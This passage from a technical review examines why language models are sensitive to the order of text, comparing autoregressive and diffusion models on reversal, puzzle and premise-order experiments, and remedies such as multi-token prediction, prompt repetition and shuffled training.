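Bachmann and Nagarajan's result holds in one narrow setting, where every training problem is equally deep, but Frydenlund shows that it doesn't generalize to next-token prediction as a whole. Ordinary text probably contains problems of many depths, so it should resemble Frydenlund's versions of the task more than the original. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still describes the original task as a textbook counterexample to next-token learning, but it also attributes the failure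 to what the model learns in training rather than what it could represent.

Other researchers kept the left-to-right model and changed what it had to predict. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict the next $k$ tokens at each position, using a separate output for each:

$$L_k = -\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log q_j(x_{i+j}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

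Here $n$ is the length of the text and $q_j$ is the output that predicts $j$ tokens ahead. With $k=1$ this is ordinary training. When answering, the model uses only the first output and writes one token at a time. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, predicting two tokens ahead reached 100% accuracy after training on 500,000 examples, while ordinary training stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data.

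Huang and colleagues analysed why this happens in a simplified two-layer transformer, using two paths of three nodes. When the model has to choose the middle node, the extra output predicts the goal, which is already in the prompt. Learning this trains the first layer to attend to the goal, so the second layer only has to find the node that points to it. With next-token training alone, the signals to the two layers are entangled and the model doesn't learn this method.

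Predicting several tokens also helped in tasks without the Clever Hans cheat. In a tree that branches at every node, the previous node never determines the next one. Ordinary training improved with more data on this task, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. On Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, accuracy rose from 60.27% with ordinary training to 64.93% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead. On 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem, it rose from 10.40% to 87.47%.

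*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found, however, that predicting four tokens ahead failed on graphs with five paths of length five. Only a model trained to predict the order in which upcoming tokens appear solved them perfectly. Kitouni and colleagues reached 100% on a path-finding task of this kind by hiding a random share of the tokens during training, compared with about 50% for next-token training. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept next-token prediction but inserted a node from later in the path as a subgoal earlier in the training text, which helped on longer paths.

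### Likely answers and unlikely ones

Next-token training could also affect the answers of large models in a way that has nothing to do with hard first steps. A model trained to predict internet text learns which texts are likely, and this could influence its answers even when a task has only one correct answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that accuracy would be higher when the task, the correct output or the input is more probable as text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results:

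| What varied | Task | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| The output | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The output | Writing a list of words in reverse | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding a sentence in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 made far more mistakes reversing a list of words when the result was not a sensible sentence, even though the same mechanical rule applies in both cases.

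Some of the wrong answers look like attempts to write ordinary English. GPT-4 could decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, the most common version online. When the shift was 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the prediction as following from a Bayesian analysis, which can be written as

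$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{input}) \propto p(\text{answer})\,p(\text{input}\mid\text{answer})$$

Suppose the coded letters make the right answer 20 times more plausible than a wrong one. If the two are equally likely as English, the right answer has a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. If the wrong one is 100 times more likely as English, the right answer's probability drops to 20/120, or about 17%. A model that decodes every letter with certainty would not be affected by how likely each answer is as English, so this influence should fade as a model gets better at the task.

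The output comparisons are better evidence than the comparisons between common and rare tasks because they keep the task the same. When the tasks differ, a model has also had more training on the common one. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the models made mistakes, so the figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

The same researchers later tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to think at length, in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024). It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. Probability affected it less, but it was still more accurate when the task or the correct answer was more probable, and it used fewer thinking tokens in those cases.

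The probability of the input text could account for part of the sensitivity to premise order. A shuffled list of premises is probably a less likely text than an orderly one, so a model might handle it worse for that reason alone. But McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input mattered less than the probability of the output, and the correct conclusion is the same in either order. Input probability is therefore unlikely to explain drops as large as those in the 2024 logic puzzles.

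### From toy models to deployed ones

When researchers train a model from scratch on artificial data, they control everything it sees. If it learns one format and fails at another, the format is the cause, which is hard to establish for a commercial model with an unknown training history. Such experiments can also show that a failure comes from the training method rather than the architecture, for example when the same transformer solves a path-finding task after researchers change its training objective. They are much weaker evidence of how large an effect will be in a deployed model, or whether a remedy will work there.

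When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition, the reversed format produced worse results than the normal one. GPT-3 had already been trained on many sums in the usual order, and the new format interfered with what it had learned. This interference outweighed the benefit of the easier steps in reversed addition.

Path-finding has carried over better. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, ran a similar task on models from a transformer with 1.6 million parameters up to GPT-5.4, asking only for the first node. They trained each model on paths of a single length and required it to answer without writing out any steps. The table shows the longest paths, counted in nodes after the start, on which each model did better than chance:

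| Model | How it learned the task | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest paths had four nodes after the start, just beyond the small transformer's limit, so the two experiments agree about small models. GPT-4o is far larger, but its limit was only two nodes higher. Size helped more with the number of paths, since only the large models succeeded on graphs with ten paths.

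The limit is more in what the models learn during training than in what they can do. Models fine-tuned directly on paths of six, seven or eight nodes never got above chance, but some models trained on shorter paths solved paths of up to eight nodes. Saparov and colleagues (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, trained small transformers on a mixture of easy and hard searches, and these models handled at least 15 steps without writing any of them down.

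When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward search before answering, the models solved paths of 20 nodes after 20 training updates. Deployed models can usually write out such steps, so the limits in the table apply mainly when a model must answer immediately or does not search backward.

Artificial tasks also leave out clues that real problems contain. The nodes in these graphs have arbitrary labels and the paths all have the same length, so only a full search can identify the right path. Programmers and mathematicians often have hints about which approach is promising, and so does a model trained on a lot of code and mathematics. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such hints might let a model avoid part of the difficulty, and leave open whether the same limits apply to other kinds of reasoning.

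## Comparison with models that do not write from left to right

If left-to-right processing causes order sensitivity, models that work in other orders should show less of it. The main test comes from diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds. They lose much less accuracy than autoregressive models on tasks that run backward, such as reciting the previous line of a poem or giving an answer before the reasoning. But they still do better in some orders than others, and they tend to write roughly from left to right. No published experiment appears to shuffle the premises of a reasoning problem for a diffusion language model, so the evidence on premise order is indirect.

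### How a masked diffusion model learns and writes

The best-known open example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter transformer from *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It has no causal mask, so the state at each token can draw on the whole text.

Suppose the question is "What is 4 × 2 + 3?" and the training text answers "11 because 8 plus 3". Counting each word or number as one token, a training step goes like this:

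1. The training program picks a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, say 0.4.
2. It hides each token with probability $t$. This might leave "\_\_ because 8 \_\_ 3".
3. The model predicts all the hidden tokens at once from the visible ones.
4. The model pays a penalty for the hidden tokens only:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log q(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

If the model gives "11" a probability of 0.5 and "plus" 0.8, the penalty is (0.69 + 0.22)/0.4, or about 2.3. Dividing by $t$ compensates for the fewer tokens hidden at a low rate.

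An autoregressive model gets five prediction problems from this answer, one per token. A diffusion model can get 80, because each of the five tokens can be hidden alongside any of the 16 combinations of the other four. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out, left-to-right prediction is one of the many orders this covers. Kitouni and colleagues' remedy for the reversal curse works in nearly the same way.

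To write an answer, LLaDA starts with nothing but blanks after the prompt. In each round it predicts every blank, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and masks the rest again. With made-up probabilities, three rounds might look like this:

| Round | Answer so far | Best guess for each blank | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ | 11 (0.40), because (0.95), 8 (0.70), plus (0.90), 3 (0.80) | because, plus |
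| 2 | \_\_ because \_\_ plus \_\_ | 11 (0.50), 8 (0.95), 3 (0.96) | 8, 3 |
| 3 | \_\_ because 8 plus 3 | 11 (0.99) | 11 |

The model finalizes the first token of the answer last, whereas an autoregressive model would have to commit to "11" before writing anything else.

The program that runs the model, not training, sets the order in which the blanks are filled. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) notes that this order determines which tokens the model can rely on when it predicts later ones. Random order is simplest, but *Lookahead Unmasking Elicits Accurate Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that filling in the tokens the model is most confident about first consistently works better.

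### Poems recited backward

Nie and colleagues took 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave each model one line and asked for either the next or the previous one.

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 |
| LLaDA-8B | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 |

The paper reports that LLaDA beat the other two models by a large margin at reciting backward. This overstates the result, since LLaDA's lead of 4.4 points over Qwen2.5 on 496 pairs could be chance. LLaDA's gap between forward and backward accuracy is smaller mainly because it was much worse at reciting forward. That is probably because it had seen less text, as Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, about eight times as many.

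The backward score as a share of the forward score is a better measure of the effect of direction. It is 87% for LLaDA, 50% for Qwen2.5 and 41% for GPT-4o, which suggests that LLaDA can recall most of what it knows in either direction. However, the poems LLaDA knew were probably the most famous ones, which might be easier for any model to recall backward. Comparing LLaDA with an autoregressive model trained on the same text would show whether this explains the difference. Nie and colleagues built such models for other benchmarks, but the poem results don't include them.

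### Facts learned by a diffusion model

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffER* that diffusion models still have the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA further on 1,513 facts, all in the form "A's parent is B", and then taught it to answer "A's parent is whom?"

| Test question | What it asks for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | The parent, as in training | 92.00% |
| Whose child is A? | The parent, in other words | 24.45% |
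| Whose parent is B? | The child | 24.92% |
| Who is B's child? | The child | 46.73% |

Both reversed questions cause a large drop, but so does "Whose child is A?", which asks for the parent just as the training did. Much of the loss therefore comes from the wording of the question, and the experiment can't show how much comes from direction. He, Wei and colleagues also trace 27% of errors to fragmented names, which they attribute to diffusion training often hiding only part of a name. Kitouni and colleagues found a similar problem with hiding a fixed share of the tokens. However, a method that hides whole names and adds some reversed facts raised the two reversed scores by only one to three points.

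It is less obvious than it seems why a diffusion model should be able to reverse facts at all. From "A is B", training can produce "\_\_ is B", which teaches the model to find A when the blank comes before B. The reversed question, "B is \_\_", puts the blank after B, and the model never practised that. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains the transfer in a model with a single layer, where the support that B gives to A as the missing token is a product:

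$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how much the blank at position $i$ attends to B at position $j$, and $Y_{A,B}$ is the strength of the stored link from B to A. This link doesn't depend on position, so a model that strengthens it in forward order can reuse it in reverse order, as long as the blank still attends to B.

The paper tested this by training one-layer models on pairs of letters in forward order only. Diffusion models answered 34% to 56% of reversed questions correctly, depending on text length, while an autoregressive model answered 0% correctly. The diffusion model's accuracy also depended on how it encoded positions. On the shortest texts, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when each position had its own learned code, 43.1% with the rotary encoding that LLaDA and Dream use, and 99.8% with ALiBi, a method that only adjusts attention by distance. All three versions had the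 same training objective and no causal mask, so removing left-to-right processing makes reversal possible but does not guarantee it. In LLaDA, forward-only fine-tuning steadily raised the probability of the correct reversed answer, but that probability stayed below the forward answer's.

### Answers written before the reasoning

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested generation order by asking models to write either their reasoning or their answer first. In their benchmark, models must find three or four numbers hidden in about 1,000 tokens of filler and use them to compute a formula, from X + Y + Z up to (X − Y × Z) × W. They also ran LLaDA with several rules for choosing which blanks to fill.

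| Model and rule | Reasoning first | Answer first | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 |
| LLaDA, most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 |
| LLaDA, strictly left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 |

LLaDA beat Qwen by 27.9 points when the answer came first, though it was much weaker when the reasoning came first. Yu and colleagues attribute this to LLaDA postponing hard tokens. On average, it had settled the answer by round 10 of 256 for the simplest formula and by round 203 for the hardest. Postponing hard tokens isn't always enough, since the model solved only one of the 109 hardest problems.

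Freedom to choose the order accounts for only about a third of LLaDA's lead over Qwen. In the last row, where LLaDA had to write from left to right, it lost 10.1 points of that lead but kept the other 17.8. The remaining lead must come from other differences between the models. One possibility is that LLaDA's state at the first blank can draw on its states at all the later blanks, which might let it do some of the reasoning before it writes anything.

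Training history also matters. Dream, a diffusion model adapted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5, lost about 46% of its accuracy on the school arithmetic of GSM8K when it had to give its answer before its reasoning. Qwen2.5 lost 67% and LLaDA 4%. In Ok and Lee's experiment, Dream performed almost equally well whether a passage came before or after the options, so a model can be robust to presentation order and still be sensitive to generation order.

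The test is also unusually hard for an autoregressive model, because Qwen2.5-7B could not think before its visible reply began. The 62-point drop measures how much worse the model does when it answers without thinking, and whether today's leading models think before answering depends mostly on their settings.

### Countdown and Sudoku

The best-controlled comparisons use small models trained from scratch on puzzles. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained autoregressive and diffusion models on the same 500,000 Countdown problems, which ask for a target number to be made from given numbers by arithmetic. For example, 97, 38, 3 and 17 make 14, because 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42 and 42/3 = 14.

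| Model | Parameters | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, from scratch | 85 million | 95.9% | 45.8% | 5.1% |
| Autoregressive, fine-tuned LLaMA | 13 billion | 96.5% | 51.1% | 7.4% |
| Earlier diffusion method (D3PM) | 85 million | 99.4% | 83.1% | 27.6% |
| Ye and colleagues' diffusion method | 85 million | 99.5% | 91.5% | 46.6% |

Their own method gives extra weight in training to tokens that are hard for the model. The D3PM row shows that most of the advantage on four numbers doesn't depend on this weighting. On Sudoku, a diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved every test puzzle, while the autoregressive models solved 20.7% when trained from scratch and 32.9% with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

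The autoregressive models' mistakes on Countdown seem to result from committing too early. They got the arithmetic wrong in 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second ones and 48.9% of third ones. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, one model wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. The first two equations are correct but leave 11 and 64, which cannot be combined to make 87. The third is false because the model had to end on 87. Ye and colleagues call this kind of error the regretful compromise.

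They found the same difference on a path-finding task that they modeled on Bachmann and Nagarajan's but designed so that writing the path backward would not help. With 50,000 training examples, the diffusion model was right at every distance between the fork in the path and the goal, while the autoregressive model beat guessing only when the fork was at most one step from the goal. An autoregressive model with 1.5 billion parameters still had this problem, but a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did not.

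An autoregressive model can also recover by searching. On the game of 24, which is Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target, GPT-4 solved 4.0% of problems with a chain of thought and 74.0% when a program made it explore several partial solutions and abandon the bad ones. The diffusion model solved 76.0% with a small fraction of the computation. Training an autoregressive model to write out its search helped much less, reaching 54.2% on Countdown with four numbers. The paper includes no model trained to think at length, so its results show that left-to-right writing handicaps models that must get each step right the first time, but not whether it handicaps models that can try an approach, check it and start again.

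### Which blank to fill first

Having no fixed direction doesn't help if the model fills in the blanks in a bad order. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model on Sudoku and changed only the rule for choosing which cell to fill next. They compared the diffusion model with two autoregressive models, one of which was taught the right order of cells for each training puzzle.

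| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, not taught the order | 42 million | 9.73% | Not given |
| Autoregressive, taught the order | 42 million | 87.18% | 32.57% |
| Diffusion, random order | 6 million | 6.88% | 3.62% |
| Diffusion, highest probability first | 6 million | 18.51% | 9.44% |
| Diffusion, largest margin first | 6 million | 89.49% | 49.88% |

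The last rule picks the cell with the largest difference in probability between its two most likely digits. Suppose the model gives one cell a 49% chance of being 5 and a 48% chance of being 7, and gives another a 45% chance of being 3 and at most 10% for any other digit. If it chose by highest probability, it would fill in the first cell, even though 5 and 7 are almost equally likely there, whereas this rule would have it fill in the second.

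The same trained model thus solves 7% or 89% of the puzzles depending on the order in which it writes, and in random order it does slightly worse than the ordinary autoregressive model. An autoregressive model that learned the order comes within about two points of the best diffusion result on the standard puzzles but falls well behind on the harder ones. On these puzzles, finding a good order matters more than whether the model has a causal mask. The effect of order varies by puzzle and was smaller in Ye and colleagues' Countdown experiment, where the model scored 85.6% in random order and 91.5% in easiest-first order. Kim and colleagues point out that Ye and colleagues' perfect Sudoku score came from a much easier set of puzzles.

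Ordinary text, unlike Sudoku, has a natural direction. Kim and colleagues measured how well a diffusion model trained on text predicts tokens in different orders. Its average loss (lower is better) was 3.171 from left to right, 3.212 in an order closer to left-to-right than random, and 3.245 in a random order, even though its training had favoured none of them. They also trained separate models, each to predict text in one fixed, scrambled order. These models did worse than one trained from left to right, but the gap shrank as the order came closer to left-to-right. Part of the preference for left-to-right order therefore comes from the text itself.

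### Diffusion models that write from left to right anyway

Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, measured how closely diffusion models follow the reading order when they fill in the most confident tokens first. Let $p_c$ be the position that the model fills at step $c$, and $M_{c-1}$ the set of positions still blank just before it. For an answer of $L$ tokens the score is

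$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{c=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\left[\,p_c = \min M_{c-1}\right]$$

which is the share of steps that fill the leftmost remaining blank. A model that fills four positions in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 scores 0.75, because only the third step skips a blank. Strict left-to-right writing scores 1.

| Model | Score | Score after training on long chains of thought | Accuracy in its own order | Accuracy from left to right |
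|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.73 | 0.81 | 51.9% | 71.9% |
| Dream-7B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 78.2% | 78.2% |

Dream writes almost exactly like an autoregressive model. LLaDA's lower score may still be inflated, because the researchers made it work in blocks to keep its output valid. LLaDA was also 20 points more accurate when forced to write from left to right. Yu and colleagues found the opposite on their benchmark, so LLaDA's own choice of order isn't reliably better. When the researchers chose positions at random, scores fell to near zero and accuracy on mathematics problems dropped sharply.

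They attribute the models' left-to-right writing to the training data. In both web text and written-out reasoning, earlier passages make later ones much easier to predict, and training on long chains of thought pushed both models further toward writing from left to right. This fits the idea that language models learn order habits from text, since these models had no causal mask to impose them. It also weakens comparisons between autoregressive and diffusion models, because a diffusion model that has learned to write from left to right is a poor example of a model that doesn't.

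### Premise order in diffusion models

*Where to Place the Query?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) comes closest to a premise-order experiment. The researchers gave LLaDA and Dream four solved examples and tried the question in every position before, between and after them. The models did best on GSM8K with the question at the end, the usual place, and on Sudoku with it at the start. Accuracy typically varied little with the question's position, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on Countdown, about the same as when the researchers changed the examples. On GSM8K, the models wrote their answers from left to right when the question came last, but filled in both ends and worked toward the middle when it came first.

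The models also attended most to the examples closest to the question. Autoregressive models have a similar bias toward recent text, so some effects of position can occur without a causal mask.

When premises are shuffled, putting a fact last should hurt a diffusion model less than an autoregressive model, because the diffusion model's state at a rule can take account of a fact that appears later. But a diffusion model would still have any habit it learned from ordinary text of using rules in the order listed. Running the 2024 logic puzzles on a diffusion model and an autoregressive model trained on the same text could separate these two effects. In late 2025, *Masks Can Be Distracting* noted that there was still no comprehensive evaluation of how masked diffusion training affects the use of context.

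Newer diffusion models are available for such a test. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to 100 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that outperforms both LLaDA and Dream on average. The order experiments described here on general-purpose diffusion models all used the older LLaDA and Dream. Long proofs might still be a problem, because *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) found that diffusion models lack the basic abilities needed for long chains of thought, and that prompting them to reflect on their work helps little. If a model fails most 12-rule proofs in any order, testing it would reveal little about the effect of shuffling the rules.

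## Attempts to remove order sensitivity

Researchers have tried to remove order sensitivity by changing the prompt, the training data and the attention mask, and each attempt also tests an explanation of the cause. Blocking attention between answer options makes a model's answer independent of their order with little or no loss of accuracy, but this works because the model doesn't have to combine options, whereas it does have to combine premises. Training on shuffled problems made a small model equally accurate on forward, random and backward lists of premises, though only on artificial arithmetic. Repeating the prompt helps models that answer immediately, but it usually helps much less when models reason first.

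### Sorting the premises first

If a model reasons best when each premise comes just before the step that needs it, one remedy is to put the premises in that order beforehand. In *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a language model does this in three stages:

1. It links each premise to the premises it depends on, such as "if B then C" to "if A then B".
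2. It starts from the question, follows the links to build a tree of relevant premises, and drops the rest.
3. It receives a new prompt that lists the remaining premises in the order of the tree, and answers from that.

The table compares this method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. ProofWriter uses artificial rules, here with proofs five steps deep. FOLIO contains logic problems in ordinary English, and DI-GSM contains school arithmetic problems whose sentences are out of order and sometimes irrelevant.

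| Model | Test | Step by step | Sorted and pruned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ProofWriter | 77.3% | 96.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ProofWriter | 65.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | FOLIO | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | FOLIO | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | DI-GSM | 83.3% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DI-GSM | 85.6% | 86.4% |

The gains are large only on the artificial rules. Of the 132 problems in DI-GSM, GPT-4o solved two more and Claude one more. Even on ProofWriter, order may account for only part of the gain, because the method also removes irrelevant premises. In Chen and colleagues' logic puzzles, adding ten distracting rules lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy more than any reordering did.

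Sorting can also introduce errors. Liu, Yan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo solved 71 of 132 DI-GSM problems after sorting, compared with 91 of 132 in their original, orderly form. It failed 35 problems after sorting that it had solved in their original form. In 10 of them, the model had linked the premises in the wrong order, and in the other 25 it had left a premise unlinked or dropped it.

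The method took an average of 3.87 calls to the model and about 2,400 tokens per ProofWriter problem, compared with 24.71 calls and about 21,900 tokens for LAMBADA, an earlier method that searches backward from the question. The sorting method can't help identify the cause of order sensitivity, because a sorted list should help whether a model is limited by the causal mask or tends to use premises in the order given.

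### Repeating the prompt

Repeating the prompt is a more direct test of whether the causal mask causes order sensitivity. Each premise in the second copy can attend to every premise in the first, including those that come after it in the list.

Leviathan and colleagues tested repeating the whole prompt on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in early 2025. When the models were asked to answer without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. Their significance threshold was loose (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only three or four significant gains and about as many significant losses. The largest gain they report was on a task that gives a list of 50 names and asks for the 25th, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%.

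Two results suggest that repeating the prompt helps because of the causal mask. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the extra length was not responsible. Repetition also helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question. In that order, the mask prevents the options from attending to the question unless the prompt is repeated.

Repeating only the question gives mixed results. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that it neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets, but Xu, Tao and colleagues (2024) found that asking a model to reread the question improved its reasoning. The results may differ because the question in an arithmetic word problem includes all the premises, so repeating it repeats them too, whereas the question in a reading test is usually a single sentence about a separate passage.

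**Why repetition contains every order.** Suppose that a prompt lists three premises in backward order:

1. If B then C.
2. If A then B.
3. A is true.

A solver working forward from the facts wants them in the order 3, 2, 1. Written three times, the list is

$$1\;2\;\mathbf{3}\quad 1\;\mathbf{2}\;3\quad \mathbf{1}\;2\;3$$

and the premises in bold are in the order 3, 2, 1. The same trick works for any order: take the first premise needed from the first copy, the second from the second copy and the third from the third. In general, $k$ copies of a list of $k$ items contain all $k!$ orderings as subsequences. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, prove this for documents mixed with irrelevant ones.

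Most orders need fewer copies. A reader needs a new copy only when the next premise comes earlier in the list than the last one used:

| Order needed | Copies required |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 |

Two copies of three premises cover five of the six possible orders. The proof guarantees only that the right order is present, and the model still has to find it among the other premises.

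In practice a solver doesn't know how many documents matter, so Yu, Kim and colleagues used two or three copies. They tested models on three sets of questions that require combining several documents. The table gives the average word-overlap score, from 0 to 100, across nine question types.

| Model | Immediate answer, one copy | Two copies | Step by step, one copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
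| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 55.7 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.1 | 59.7 | 64.1 | 64.8 |

Repetition helped every model that answered immediately. It helped less when the models reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o mini gained almost nothing. Leviathan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the whole prompt. When they asked models to think step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Models often restate part of the prompt when they reason in writing, so repeating it beforehand may add less.

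It is less clear that repetition works by supplying the right order. Yu, Kim and colleagues ranked 120 orderings of the same five documents by how probable each one made the correct answer, and repetition helped most in the worst-ranked orderings. Some of this was bound to happen, because an ordering chosen for its low score tends to do better when anything about the prompt changes. When they reversed or shuffled the second copy, Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 56 points on one set of questions, compared with 54 when both copies had the same order. Repeating the documents seems to help in itself, whichever orderings it adds.

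Repeating the prompt uses more input tokens but no more output tokens. Leviathan and colleagues saw no increase in response time except in Anthropic's models on very long prompts. Repetition also duplicates irrelevant material. In an artificial task that required tracing a short list of numbers backward, Yu, Kim and colleagues found that a few extra copies raised accuracy by 30 to 70 points, but Qwen's accuracy fell again with many copies. The fall was smaller when the prompt had fewer irrelevant lists.

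### Training on shuffled problems

If models learn order sensitivity from text, training on many orders should weaken it. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn’t Matter, But Reasoning Does*, used two methods to fine-tune three open models on logic problems. The first added a copy of each problem with its premises shuffled. The second added a written proof to each problem and a copy of that proof with its steps in another valid order.

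A proof's steps can't go in just any order, because some use the results of others. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write the proofs and list which earlier steps each step used. This gives a graph of dependencies with no loops. To build a valid order, repeatedly pick any step whose prerequisites have already appeared. In one of their examples, step 3 uses step 2, step 4 uses step 3, and step 5 uses steps 1 and 4. Steps 2, 3 and 4 must keep their sequence and step 5 must come last, but step 1 can go anywhere before it:

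- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- 2, 1, 3, 4, 5
- 2, 3, 1, 4, 5
- 2, 3, 4, 1, 5

Only 4 of the 120 possible orders are valid. Llama 3 8B scored 76.9% on FOLIO problems with shuffled premises after training on valid reorderings, but 69.2% after training on random ones that ignored the dependencies.

Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on three logic tests, first with the premises in their original order and then with them shuffled.

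| Training | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62.9 / 61.8 | 54.9 / 52.9 | 44.2 / 44.5 |
| Answers, plus shuffled premises | 70.7 / 69.0 | 63.1 / 62.6 | 58.7 / 58.4 |
| Proofs | 66.5 / 64.7 | 64.6 / 61.6 | 65.1 / 62.9 |
| Proofs, plus reordered steps | 68.6 / 67.5 | 66.3 / 63.0 | 68.1 / 67.4 |

Training on shuffled premises raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points, by nearly the same amount whether the test premises were in their original order or shuffled. The gap between the two orders was at most two points before this training, and it grew slightly in Llama 3. The extra training data therefore made the models better at logic in general, and the experiment shows little about order sensitivity. The gap may have been so small because the tests' original order isn't necessarily forward order.

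Some of the gains may also be unreliable. He, He and colleagues repeated the premise experiment on RuleTaker, one of the three tests, with training problems shuffled to different degrees, measured by Kendall's tau. Mistral scored 69.1% at a tau of about −0.2, 51.0% at 0 and 69.0% at 0.2. A smooth effect of order can't explain this drop and recovery. RuleTaker has only two possible answers, so 51% is no better than guessing, and that training run probably failed. Mistral's answers-only run, which scored 52.9%, looks like a similar failure, and it is the baseline for one of the largest gains they report.

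MEND, a similar method, gives a much clearer result. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial arithmetic problems in which some quantities are given and the rest must be calculated from them. MEND shuffles the statements in each training problem and adds irrelevant ones, but leaves the written solution unchanged. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, averaged over problems of one to four steps.

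| Method | Forward order | Random order | Backward order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on forward order only | 77.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| Same problems, plus reordered solutions | 79.6% | 44.1% | 32.9% |
| Forward training, then a vote over eight paraphrases | 64.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| MEND | 80.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% |

MEND eliminated a gap of about 40 points between forward and backward order without changing the architecture. All the models compared use the same causal mask, so the training data must have caused most of the gap. Reordering the solutions did not improve results on problems with premises in random or backward order, which suggests that a model must be trained on the kind of variation it will face. However, these models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them work around the mask.

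The first row is an extreme case because those models were fine-tuned only on forward lists, and ordinary training text is more varied. On iGSM, a different arithmetic benchmark, the comparison model scored between 71.0% and 73.0% in all three orders, so there was no order effect to remove. MEND still raised the scores to between 82.8% and 84.4%. Yao, Cen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly arithmetic and logic. The shuffled problems were also similar to one another, because a program generated all of them.

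### Hiding the parts from one another

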